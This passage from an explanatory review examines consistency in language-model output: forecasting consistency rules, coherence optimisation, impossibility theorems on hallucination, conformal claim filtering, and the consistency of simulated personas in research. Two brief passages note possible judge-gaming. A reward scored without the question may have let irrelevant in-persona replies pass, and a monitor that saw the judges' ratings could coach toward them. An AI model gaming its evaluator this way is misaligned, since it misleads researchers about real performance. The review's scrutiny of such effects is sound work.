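| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 to 0.003, and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair made the forecasts more consistent on its own rule. But repairing negation made them less accurate and, over all ten rules, less consistent. The model may handle negated questions badly, as other models do in logic tests. If so, averaging the two forecasts would make the better one less accurate. Accuracy improved slightly with the paraphrase and expected-evidence repairs, perhaps because averaging several forecasts cancels some random error. Almost all of that gain came in the first round, and Paleka and colleagues do not consider it reliable.

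### When more consistency brings more truth

When Paleka and colleagues compared models, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. One consistency rule requires that the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency on this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions based on news articles.

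Part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so making a given model more consistent won't necessarily improve its forecasts. Some rules are also too easy to satisfy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question obeys the rules for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, even though its answers are uninformative. It fails the rule with the high correlation, which requires an answer of 25% (50% of 50%).

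*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a model can become more accurate by making its answers fit together, without anyone marking them. Coherence here means how well the model can predict each answer from the others, which is broader than the absence of contradictions. The coherence of a set of answers is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Its absolute value is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model.

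In their example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, while 17.5% use mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips. Mustard ties with "other" as the most popular choice for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is equally popular for chips. Picking the most likely answer to each question separately can therefore give mustard and ketchup, but mayonnaise for both is the more coherent pair, with a base-2 log probability of −1.74 compared with −2.51.

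To find coherent answers, the program repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it, with the current answers to all the other questions in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues prove that, after many steps, this produces sets of answers in proportion to their probability under the model, or to a power of that probability, which favours the most coherent sets more strongly. The proof assumes that the order of answers in the prompt makes no difference, which is only approximately true of real language models.

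Whether those answers are true depends on the model that measures coherence. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy for a method that also uses N correctly labelled examples. Leaving out a term for the level of confidence, the limit is

1 − √(2(2b + 1.44) / N)

where b is the number of bits the model needs to describe the true answers. If b is 50, then 1,000 examples guarantee an accuracy of about 55%, and 10,000 guarantee about 86%. If b is 500, a thousand examples guarantee nothing. More consistency therefore brings more truth when the true answers already fit together well in the model's view, and its mistakes are scattered exceptions. In the paper's preliminary experiments, coherence was a better guide to truth than the verdict of a language-model judge. But if the training text repeats a mistake in many connected forms, as with a popular myth, the false answers may support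 one another better than the true ones do, and the same procedure will replace true answers with false ones.

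## What has been proved about complete removal

A program that answers every request with "I am a language model" never contradicts itself. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, use this example to show that avoiding errors is easy when the output doesn't have to vary. Removing all contradictions is therefore interesting only if the generator also keeps its breadth, meaning how much of the range of acceptable texts it can still produce.

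With a perfect checker, rejection sampling can return every consistent story the generator can write and no contradictory ones. Such a checker exists for some texts. Given enough time, a logic solver can determine whether any story with a fixed cast is consistent, provided the story has been correctly translated into logic. No theorem can therefore show that all text generators must contradict themselves.

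Several theorems nevertheless seem to show something close to this. Most concern "hallucination", the usual name for plausible but false output, and each defines it differently.

### A truth chosen to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that takes any string of text and always returns an answer. A function f gives the one correct answer to each input. Training on correct examples produces a series of versions of the model, starting with the untrained one and adding another after each example. The model hallucinates if every version gets at least one input wrong.

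Their first theorem covers any list of models that a program can generate, including an infinite one. For each such list, there is a computable f on which every version of every model hallucinates. The proof is a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table illustrates it with three invented models that answer questions with numbers.

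| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal (4, 2 and 6), so Model 1 gets question 1 wrong, Model 2 gets question 2 wrong and Model 3 gets question 3 wrong. Further training doesn't help, because each new version of a model is another row in the table. A second theorem shows that every model makes infinitely many errors. In its proof, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers given by Models 1 to n. The correct answers in the table already meet this condition, so Model 1 gets all three questions wrong and Model 2 gets the last two wrong.

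A third theorem applies the argument to each model separately and shows that for every model there is some f on which it hallucinates. The theorem does not show that any one question makes all models hallucinate, because f is computable and another program could answer all of f's questions correctly. Xu and colleagues also note two exceptions. A model that never answers does not hallucinate, and the theorem does not cover a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

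The theorem is about disagreement with an outside truth, f, and its proof depends on the freedom to pick any f after seeing what the model would answer. That freedom doesn't help with contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself depends on what the text says. If a model writes that Ines has a brother, no choice of f can turn that sentence into a contradiction.

The result from Xu and colleagues is more relevant to critic models. Whether a set of statements is consistent has a right answer, and their list of problems that language models can't always solve includes the NP-complete one that logic solvers face. Existing models always answer within a time limited by a fixed power of the text's length. Unless NP-complete problems have a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt, a critic model on its own can't check every possible text perfectly.

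But a filter can reject every text that the critic can't settle in time, just as it can when a solver times out. So even this limit narrows the range of texts the filter accepts, but doesn't make it accept a contradiction.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply to these theorems in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, arguing that the number of inputs a model gets wrong is a poor measure of how often it is wrong. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users see an error in fewer than one in a million requests.

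They first strengthen the negative result by proving that there is a single truth function on which every possible language model makes infinitely many errors. (No program can compute that function, because such a program would be a model without errors.) They then prove that, for any truth function and any distribution of questions, a certain training method can make the probability of an error as small as the developer likes, given enough training examples. The examples must all be correct and drawn from the same distribution as the questions.

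The method is rote memorisation. The program stores every question in the training data with its answer, repeats that answer when the question comes up again, and returns an empty text for anything else. Very long questions are rare, so the developer can ignore those above some length. With enough data, the training set will contain nearly all the shorter questions that people are likely to ask.

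The amount of training data needed is enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth if it has to work for every possible truth function. If the answers follow no pattern and the training data covers at most half of the questions, a model can only guess the rest, and in the worst case its guesses will be wrong at least half the time on average. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend memorisation, and say that a guarantee with realistic amounts of data would need assumptions about how natural language behaves. They argue that developers who see frequent errors should blame the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

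The two results are compatible because "complete removal" means something different in each. Xu and colleagues show that a model that has to handle every truth function cannot eliminate all errors, while Suzuki and colleagues show that a model can in principle achieve any chosen error rate above zero.

A low rate of false statements also limits contradictions, because true statements can't contradict one another. If each answer has at most a one in a thousand chance of being false, a set of 100 answers contains a contradiction at most 10% of the time. This limit doesn't hold when a question has several acceptable answers. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a character in an unfinished story, then asks again in different words. A memorising program might have stored 3 May for one wording and 9 June for the other. Each date is acceptable on its own, so the program's measured error rate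 is zero, but it contradicts itself whenever it is asked both versions of the question.

### Valid text without the full range

Suzuki and colleagues consider only models that give one fixed answer to each input, so their result doesn't show whether a generator can avoid errors and keep its breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues study that question. In their setting, a language is a set of texts, such as all the true statements about the world or all the stories that fit a certain setting. The target is one language from a list that may be infinite, and the generator learns about it only from texts drawn at random from it.

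They define two goals for a generator as the number of training examples grows:

- Consistency means that the probability of its being able to write any text outside the target language, or a copy of a training example, falls to zero.
- Breadth means that the probability of its being able to write every new text in the target language rises to one.

"Consistent" therefore means valid in the target language, and has nothing directly to do with contradictions.

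Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that a generator can achieve validity for any list of languages if it doesn't also need breadth. Their algorithm lost breadth as it ran, and they asked whether a better one could achieve both validity and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so for most interesting lists of languages.

Suppose a publisher may limit how many characters a story can have, but doesn't reveal whether there is a limit or what it is. The generator sees only accepted stories, and none so far has more than eight characters. If it writes a story with nine, it may exceed the limit. But if there is no limit, never writing stories with more than eight means missing infinitely many acceptable ones. The generator can be valid without breadth by writing only stories with one character, which are always acceptable.

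More examples don't solve the problem. Suppose a program is meant to eventually work out a publisher's limit on characters, if there is one, from the stories the publisher accepts. Someone shows it stories with one character until it guesses a limit of one, then adds stories with two until it guesses two, and so on. If the program ever stops updating its guess, it is wrong about a publisher whose limit is the largest number of characters shown so far. If it always updates, it never settles on the right answer for a publisher with no limit. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved a result of this kind in 1967, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists of languages a program can tell apart using only valid examples.

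The new theorem builds on Gold and Angluin's. Suppose a generator reached both goals and could eventually write all the acceptable stories and no others. A second program could then test whether the generator can write a given story and compare the results with each rule on the list. As it tested more stories, it would eventually discard every wrong rule listed before the right one and settle on the right one. But Gold and Angluin showed that no program can do this for such lists, so the generator cannot exist.

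The argument requires a test for whether the generator can write a given text. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such a test exists for any program that writes one token at a time, which includes current language models. They report that Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later proved a version without this condition. A generator that eventually stops changing still can't succeed on these lists, even if the goal is relaxed to let it leave out any finite number of valid texts. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Kleinberg and Fan Wei have since designed an algorithm that stops making errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the target language.

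Under the theorem's definition, a model is inconsistent if it has any chance of writing an invalid text, even one in a trillion, so the result rules out only complete removal. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how much valid text a generator must give up to reach a particular error rate. Like the lower limit that Kalai and colleagues proved for base models, their result is a limit on learning from valid examples.

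The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary contradictions, because a checker for them already has the rules of logic and facts such as that an only child has no brother. There is only one possible target language, so the generator has nothing to identify. The theorem does apply when a model has to infer the rules of a persona or an invented world from samples. For example, if nobody returns from the dead in the first ten stories set in a fantasy kingdom, a model can't determine from them whether the kingdom's magic forbids it or it just hasn't happened yet.

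Examples of invalid texts remove the obstacle. If the generator also sees rejected stories, it can always use the first rule on the list of possible rules that fits every label so far. Each wrong rule before the right one eventually conflicts with some labelled story, and the generator moves on. In the publishing example, it can assume that there is no limit until it sees a rejection, after which only finitely many limits are possible. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, with such labels, a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of languages of the kind they study. They see this as a reason for developers to train models on human feedback as well as on good text. A coherence filter's rejections could serve the same purpose, but the proof assumes that every label is right, and a critic sometimes labels texts wrongly.

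### Confidence that no part of the model supplied

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) presents a limit that it describes as conditional, despite its title. It treats a model as a group of components that each hold some knowledge and compete to shape the answer.

Suppose someone asks how the talks between two countries ended, and the model's only information is that the talks took place and that one country sought a trade agreement. It could answer "I don't know", which leaves out the information it has. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, which is false or at best correct by chance. It could deny having any information about the talks, which is untrue. Or it could report the information it has and state that this doesn't include the outcome, which Karpowicz counts as a sacrifice because users may find the answer unsatisfying.

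The theorem concerns four properties that an ideal answer would have:

- The components report their knowledge truthfully.
- The answer carries no more confidence than they supplied.
- Every relevant component contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

The paper proves, for an idealised auction, that no way of combining the components' reports can guarantee all four properties when all the components compete to assert a relevant fact that they all hold. It also finds related gaps when components output probabilities and when a transformer (the usual design of a language model) adds up their contributions.

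The version with probabilities relies on Jensen's inequality, which implies that the loss of an averaged forecast is lower than the average loss of the separate forecasts. Suppose two components give the next word probabilities of 90% and 10%. Their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, or 1.74 on average, but a blended forecast of 50% has a loss of only 1 bit. The difference of 0.74 bits can't be attributed to either component alone, and it disappears if both give the word the same probability.

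That difference would be the same whether the word made the sentence true, false or contradictory. Karpowicz says that the theorem does not prove any answer wrong, and that the gap in a transformer depends on how the model is divided into components, even though the division does not change its output. The result does not imply that a model must contradict itself. The honest partial answer about the talks is consistent, and its only fault is that some users would like a more definite one.

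The paper's constructive part is more useful for a coherence filter. It distinguishes truth from support, where an answer is supported if an approved body of evidence entails everything it says, and proves under what conditions a program can check support. A consistent body of evidence can't entail two statements that contradict each other, so a filter that accepts only fully supported text removes every contradiction if the evidence is consistent and the check is exact. However, the text can't add anything the evidence leaves open. For example, if the evidence for a novel were its first chapter, the second chapter couldn't introduce any new events.

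### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

A practical guarantee has to work with imperfect checkers and allow for some errors. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee for step-by-step answers, mainly to mathematics problems. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that tests any rough score on labelled examples and turns it into a rule with a known error rate.

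Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto had earlier used this method to remove doubtful claims from a model's answer one at a time. That can leave gaps in an argument. If the filter deletes step 2 but keeps step 3, which relies on it, the reader cannot tell where step 3 came from. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is "coherently factual" if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of true knowledge.

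A list that meets this standard contains no contradictions, because everything in it follows from true premises. But the standard requires much more than consistency, and consistent fiction would fail it.

The filter has a language model split the answer into claims and draw a graph of which claims depend on which. It then gives each claim a risk score between 0 and 1. One way to score a claim is to have the model answer the question five more times and count how often the claim appears, with rarer claims getting higher scores. For any cut-off, the filter removes every claim that scores above it, and then every claim that depends on a removed one.

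### An example with α = 0.1

The developer chooses α, the largest acceptable probability that a filtered answer contains an error. In an example where α is 0.1, people have labelled 19 answers to similar questions. For each answer, the developer raises the cut-off from zero and notes the score at which the filtered answer first contains an error, called the answer's breaking point. The five lowest breaking points are 0.25, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.62.

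With n labelled answers, the rule is to take the breaking point at position α × (n + 1), rounded down, counting from the lowest. Here the position is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the breaking point there is 0.40. The filter must use a cut-off below 0.40.

In a new question, a single ferry ticket costs €8, a return costs twice as much, and Ines has €60. The model's answer contains four claims.

| Claim | Depends on | Risk score |
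|---|---|---|
| 1. A return ticket costs €16. | n/a | 0.10 |
| 2. Ines can buy three return tickets. | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3. She then has €12 left. | 1, 2 | 0.20 |
| 4. That is enough for a single ticket and a €5 lunch. | 3 | 0.60 |

Claim 4 is false, because the ticket and the lunch cost €13. The filter removes claims 2 and 4, whose scores are too high. It also removes claim 3, since "then" refers to a purchase that is no longer in the text. Only claim 1 remains. The answer is now correct, but it has lost two true claims, including the one Ines probably wanted.

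If the developer accepts an error probability of 0.2, the rule takes the fourth breaking point, 0.55. The filter then keeps the first three claims and removes only the false one.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its answer's breaking point is equally likely to have any rank among all 20, from lowest to highest. The filter fails only if the new breaking point is below 0.40, the second lowest of the other 19. It would then be the lowest or second lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poor, but poor scores make the filter remove more true claims.

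A lower α, the allowed error rate, requires more labelled answers. With 19 answers and an α of 0.01, the rule gives position 0.2, which rounds down to zero, so no cut-off is safe and the filter has to delete everything. An α of 0.001 requires at least 999 labelled answers. When α is zero, the position is zero for any number of answers, so this method can guarantee complete removal only by returning an empty text.

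### An average over similar questions

The 10% is an average over all questions and doesn't apply to each kind of question. Suppose four in five questions are easy and the filtered answers to them contain an error 2% of the time. The guarantee still holds if the answers to the hard questions contain an error 42% of the time, since 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% is 10%. Someone who asks only hard questions would then get errors much more often than 10% of the time. Like any measured contradiction rate, the guarantee also no longer applies when the subject or the model changes.

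The 10% error rate is also an average over the different sets of labelled examples that a developer might collect. With 19 examples, about one developer in twelve would get a filter whose true error rate is above 20%. With 999, the true rate would usually be within about one percentage point of 10%.

The guarantee does not measure usefulness either. In one of the experiments, 28% of a model's unfiltered answers were wrong. Replacing a random 65% of all the answers with empty text would bring the error rate below 10% without checking any of them. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore also report how much their filter keeps. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. But with α at 0.1, only 64% of the error-free answers still contained a correct final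 answer.

Some of the lost content can be recovered by giving the filtered answers back to the model and asking it to fill in the gaps. With α at 0.1, this reduced the error rate from 28% to about 11%. With answers filtered without the graph, the error rate fell only to about 17%, probably because an argument with missing steps is harder to build on. The original guarantee doesn't cover the completed answers, however, because they are new text.

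A developer could calibrate the same kind of filter to remove contradictions from stories, because the argument about ranks applies to any fault that people can label. The filter would still need the graph, because readers fill gaps with assumptions, so deleting a sentence can create a contradiction for them even though it can't in strict logic. In the fairy tale mentioned earlier, if the filter deleted the sentence where the dragon wakes, readers would assume the dragon was still asleep when it chased the prince. The graph would prevent this by showing that the chase depends on the dragon waking.

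Drawing such a graph for a long story may be the hardest part. GPT-4o, which drew most of the graphs in the study, did poorly on long answers with many claims. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried the method on biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, in which a claim depended on itself. If people label the filtered texts directly, a bad graph doesn't invalidate the error rate, but it can make the filter delete far more than necessary.

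## Simulated people who contradict their own profile

Researchers use language models as stand-ins for people because surveying a thousand people is slow and expensive, and some groups, such as students with severe attention problems, are hard to recruit. They give a model a persona, such as a retired librarian or a patient with social anxiety, and have it answer a survey, talk to a trainee doctor or try out a new product. The model's answers have to match the facts in the persona, but those facts cover only a small part of a life, and the model has to invent the rest.

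Random contradictions make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of simulated city dwellers and 40% of simulated villagers should support a new tax according to their personas, but each respondent has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer. Measured support is then 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. In general, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the chance of a reversed answer. The researcher needs nearly 60% more respondents to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

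Contradictions that all point in the same direction do more damage, because they can be mistaken for a real effect. For example, if simulated patients cheered up after a single exchange, almost any therapy would seem to work.

### An interrogation

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) takes its method from a 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. The police asked connected questions about a suspect's life, confronted the suspect with outside facts, and asked for the same story again later.

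In the automated version, a language model conducts the interview. It first asks ten questions on topics such as birth year, occupation and children, then forty follow-up questions that each build on earlier answers. If a simulated professor mentions a course, the interviewer may ask for its exact code, look it up on the web and ask the professor to confirm that it found the right one. At the end, it repeats the first ten questions.

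This can expose contradictions that don't show up when answers are compared in pairs. One simulated person gave their spouse's full name, later said that the person with that name had died in 2004, and then said the marriage took place in 2018. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true.

Another model reads the transcript, and Kim and colleagues calculate three scores between 0 and 1:

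- Internal consistency combines the share of answers that contradict nothing said earlier with the share of questions that got a proper answer.
- External consistency combines the share of factual claims that the web search did not refute with the share of answers that contained something to search for.
- Retest consistency is the share of the ten opening questions that got the same answer both times.

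The first two scores use the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either part is low. So a simulated person who answers every question with "I'd rather not say" scores zero for internal consistency, even though he never contradicts himself.

The study gave the interview to 63 people and eight groups of ten simulated people. One group came from the commercial service Character.ai. Two used models further trained to play roles, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM (the model Abdulhai and colleagues trained). The other five (Nemotron Personas, Human Simulacra, DeepPersona, Descriptive Persona and Twin-2K-500) used an ordinary model, Gemini 3 Flash, given written profiles.

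| | Answers without a contradiction | Questions properly answered | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas | 97% | 71% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 88% | 74% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 97% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
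| Twin-2K-500 | 98% | 38% | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No system matched people on all three scores. Character.ai scored higher than people on external consistency by volunteering many facts, although the search refuted about a fifth of its claims. Its simulated people also changed their answers to more than half of the opening questions when asked again. In one of the worst cases in the study, a simulated person's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944.

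Five of the eight systems contradicted themselves less often than the human participants, who did so in about 6% of their answers, or roughly three times per interview, though some of these may be the checker's mistakes. The human participants still scored higher on internal consistency because they answered more of the questions. A refusal can be realistic, since a real person may also decline to read out a marriage certificate, but a respondent who answers 38% of the questions is of little use to a survey researcher.

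Kim and colleagues also asked the opening questions again in a new conversation. Descriptive Persona repeated 98% of its answers within one interview but only 82% across two, and Twin-2K-500 fell from 95% to 79%. These systems can copy their earlier answers within an interview, but in a new one they have only the profile and probably invent whatever it leaves out. OpenCharacter repeated more of its answers across conversations (59%) than within one (14%), which suggests that the long interview itself made its answers less consistent.

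The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks, because with only ten people per system, chance affects the scores. In a second round of sampling, Descriptive Persona's internal consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The study also can't show that written profiles work better than further training, because all five profile systems ran on the same recent model and the two trained ones did not. The human participants were mostly Koreans in their twenties to forties who answered in English, so another sample might give a different human baseline.

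### Questionnaires and conduct

The interrogation covers facts such as age and occupation. It leaves out personality and opinions because an outgoing person may still prefer to stay at home. But many studies examine these traits, and a simulated person can match its profile perfectly in a questionnaire and then behave in ways that contradict it.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* with pairs of simulated Americans. Each first filled in a survey alone. The survey recorded their opinion on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, from 1 to 5, and measured how easily other people change their mind. The two then discussed the topic, and a judge model rated how much they agreed, also from 1 to 5.

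At first sight the results looked human. With the model Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical opinions to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones, and more open-minded pairs agreed more. Closer tests went wrong:

- Pairs who both strongly liked something reached 4.8, but pairs who both strongly disliked it reached only 2.6.
- Telling two opponents to take a firm stance raised their agreement by 0.20 points instead of lowering it.
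- Among pairs with opposite opinions, the least open-minded agreed the most.

Nine small open models took six such tests. Five passed the simple test on opinions and seven passed the simple test on open-mindedness, but at most one model passed any of the four harder tests.

Most of these failures are departures from what psychological theories predict about people, rather than strict contradictions. The study included no human pairs, so it couldn't confirm that real conversations would follow the theories under the same conditions. The low score for shared dislikes might also be partly a judging error, if the judge scored two people complaining about the same thing as disagreeing. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. They do show that a survey can't establish how a simulated person will act, because the survey answers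 looked fine despite these failures.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found a similar split in larger models. Seven of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played adults with strong, moderate or few symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns and filled in a clinical questionnaire about itself after turns 6, 12 and 18. Three of the seven also rated the conversations up to each of those turns as observers, including their own conversations, without seeing the persona. Scores run from 0 to 36.

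| Persona | Source of score | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | Itself | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong symptoms | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | Itself | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate symptoms | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of consistency because the persona was still in the model's context when it filled in the questionnaire, so it could copy the answers from there. In the conversation, the symptoms faded. For personas with strong symptoms, the decline was largest with GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and smallest with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points).

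Fading makes differences between groups harder to detect. Observers rated the strong and moderate personas 4.3 points apart at turn 6 and 3.2 points apart at turn 18. The standard deviation within each group also rose, from 2.5 to 3.9 for strong symptoms and from 3.9 to 4.3 for moderate ones. As a result, the difference between the groups fell from about 1.3 standard deviations to 0.8. Detecting it at turn 18 would take almost three times as many simulated people as at turn 6.

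Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention other explanations for the decline. The conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms don't show, the neutral partner may have given the speaker little to react to, or the observers may have judged longer texts differently.

### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to solve the problem with reinforcement learning. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play a patient, a student or a partner in casual conversation. A larger Llama model compared each line with the persona, without seeing the rest of the conversation, and the small model received a reward for each line judged not to conflict with the persona.

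The share of lines that the judge considered consistent rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. These increases appear to be relative to the untrained model's scores, which Abdulhai and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper as 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82. The scores after training would then be about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99, making conflicting lines at least 70% rarer. In their summary, Abdulhai and colleagues write that inconsistency fell by over 55%, but they seem to have taken the figure for casual conversation and described a rise in consistency as a fall in inconsistency.

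The same kind of judge produced both the rewards and these scores, though human raters also found the trained model's dialogues more consistent. In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time (the text gives 77% and 69%). If people disagree about more than a quarter of the cases, it is unclear what a perfect score would mean.

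In the interrogation by Kim and colleagues, an independent test with a different checker and unfamiliar questions, the trained model still avoided contradictions in 96% of its answers. But it gave a proper answer to only a fifth of the questions, and many of its replies were irrelevant. The reward may have encouraged this, because the judge scored replies without the question, so an irrelevant reply could pass if it suited the persona. The weakness may also predate the training, since nobody tested the untrained model in the same way. The model had also learned to write only one or two sentences of conversation at a time, which is poor preparation for an interrogation.

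### Reminding a model who it is

Many researchers can't retrain a model, so they remind it of its persona instead. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the symptoms in those turns alone on a scale from 0 to 54.

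In some conversations, the program sent a short reminder to stay in character, and in others it repeated the whole persona. It did this either on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptoms had drifted too far from their first rating. In another condition, a monitor model compared the latest rating of each symptom with the first and wrote a few sentences telling the student what to show more or less of. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline from turn 8 onwards, since no reminder came earlier.

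| Reminder | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
| Short, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, the student's visible symptoms fell by 72% during a chat with a friend. A researcher testing a study coach over a conversation of that length could see the same fall even if the coach had no effect. The researcher could detect this by using a control group that chats about something else for just as long, but not by comparing the results with a shorter conversation.

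The judges saw only the latest four turns, so this decline can't come from judging longer and longer texts, as it might have in *Stable Personas*. It may still come from the change of topic, since a student who has finished describing a chaotic maths lesson has fewer occasions to seem distracted.

Giving reminders only after drift worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder mattered more, and the specific instructions worked far better than the rest. Even with those instructions, the score fell by almost eight points. At the measured rate of decline, only about 1.6 of those points were lost after turn 8, so most of the drop came before the first instruction. Starting earlier might prevent some of it.

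Another reason for caution about the 87% is that the monitor had access to the same 18 ratings that determined the final score, so it could coach the student on exactly what the judges would rate. A teacher who has seen the exam can raise marks without improving anyone's grasp of the subject. Leins and colleagues treat this condition as exploratory and say that its parts need separate tests. The improvement would be more convincing if it also appeared on a different questionnaire or in clinicians' judgments.

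### Whether a consistent persona is a realistic one

All these remedies measure consistency against the persona or the first few minutes of conversation, a standard that real people don't meet because they waver and change their minds. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training may penalise justified changes. For example, a patient who slowly gains hope during therapy conflicts with a persona that describes hopelessness, and because the judge is given one line at a time, it can't tell recovery from a lapse in consistency.

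Too much consistency can also distort a study's results. Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable to the extent that its scores reflect lasting differences between people instead of passing noise. Noise weakens the correlation between two traits:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first scale × reliability of second scale)

If two traits have a true correlation of 0.5 and both scales have a reliability of 0.8, a study of real people will find about 0.4. Simulated people who answer without any noise will show the full 0.5. A researcher who relied on them would expect too strong an effect and recruit too few people for the real study.

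A better target is for simulated people to contradict themselves as often as real people do, and in the same ways. The five most consistent systems in the interrogation gave contradictory answers 2% to 4% of the time, which is as much a mismatch with the human rate of 6% as it is an achievement. The kind of mistake may matter more than the rate. People lost points on the retest partly because they replied that they had already answered, which is clearly different from forgetting their own birth year.

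Neither ADHD study recorded real people in the same conversations, so there is no human standard for judging how much a persona fades. In adults with ADHD, self-reports and observers' reports agree only moderately, so some gap between the two is realistic. If a real student's symptoms also became less visible as the chat went on, some of the decline that the reminders prevented would have been accurate. A fall from 27.5 to 7.6 in a single conversation is probably steeper than a real person's would be, but only a comparison with people could show by how much.

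### From one agent to a group

Researchers also let many simulated people interact to study how opinions spread or how cooperation breaks down. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues warn that patterns in such a group may come from unstable models instead of social processes. They did not measure this, since their conversations paired a single persona with a neutral partner.

Drift towards the middle can be hard to tell apart from persuasion. In an invented example, two agents hold opposite views on a tax, at 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. If each agent drifts a tenth of the way towards the middle in every round, whoever it talks to, the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1.4 after ten rounds. If the agents instead persuade each other, and each moves a twentieth of the way towards the other's position in every round, their positions are the same at every step as in the first case. A researcher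 who saw only these numbers might report that discussion reduces polarisation, even if the agents had only drifted.

Pairing two agents who both start at 5 instead distinguishes persuasion from drift. Persuasion would leave them at 5, while drift would still move them towards 3. An agent that talks to nobody about the tax is another useful control.

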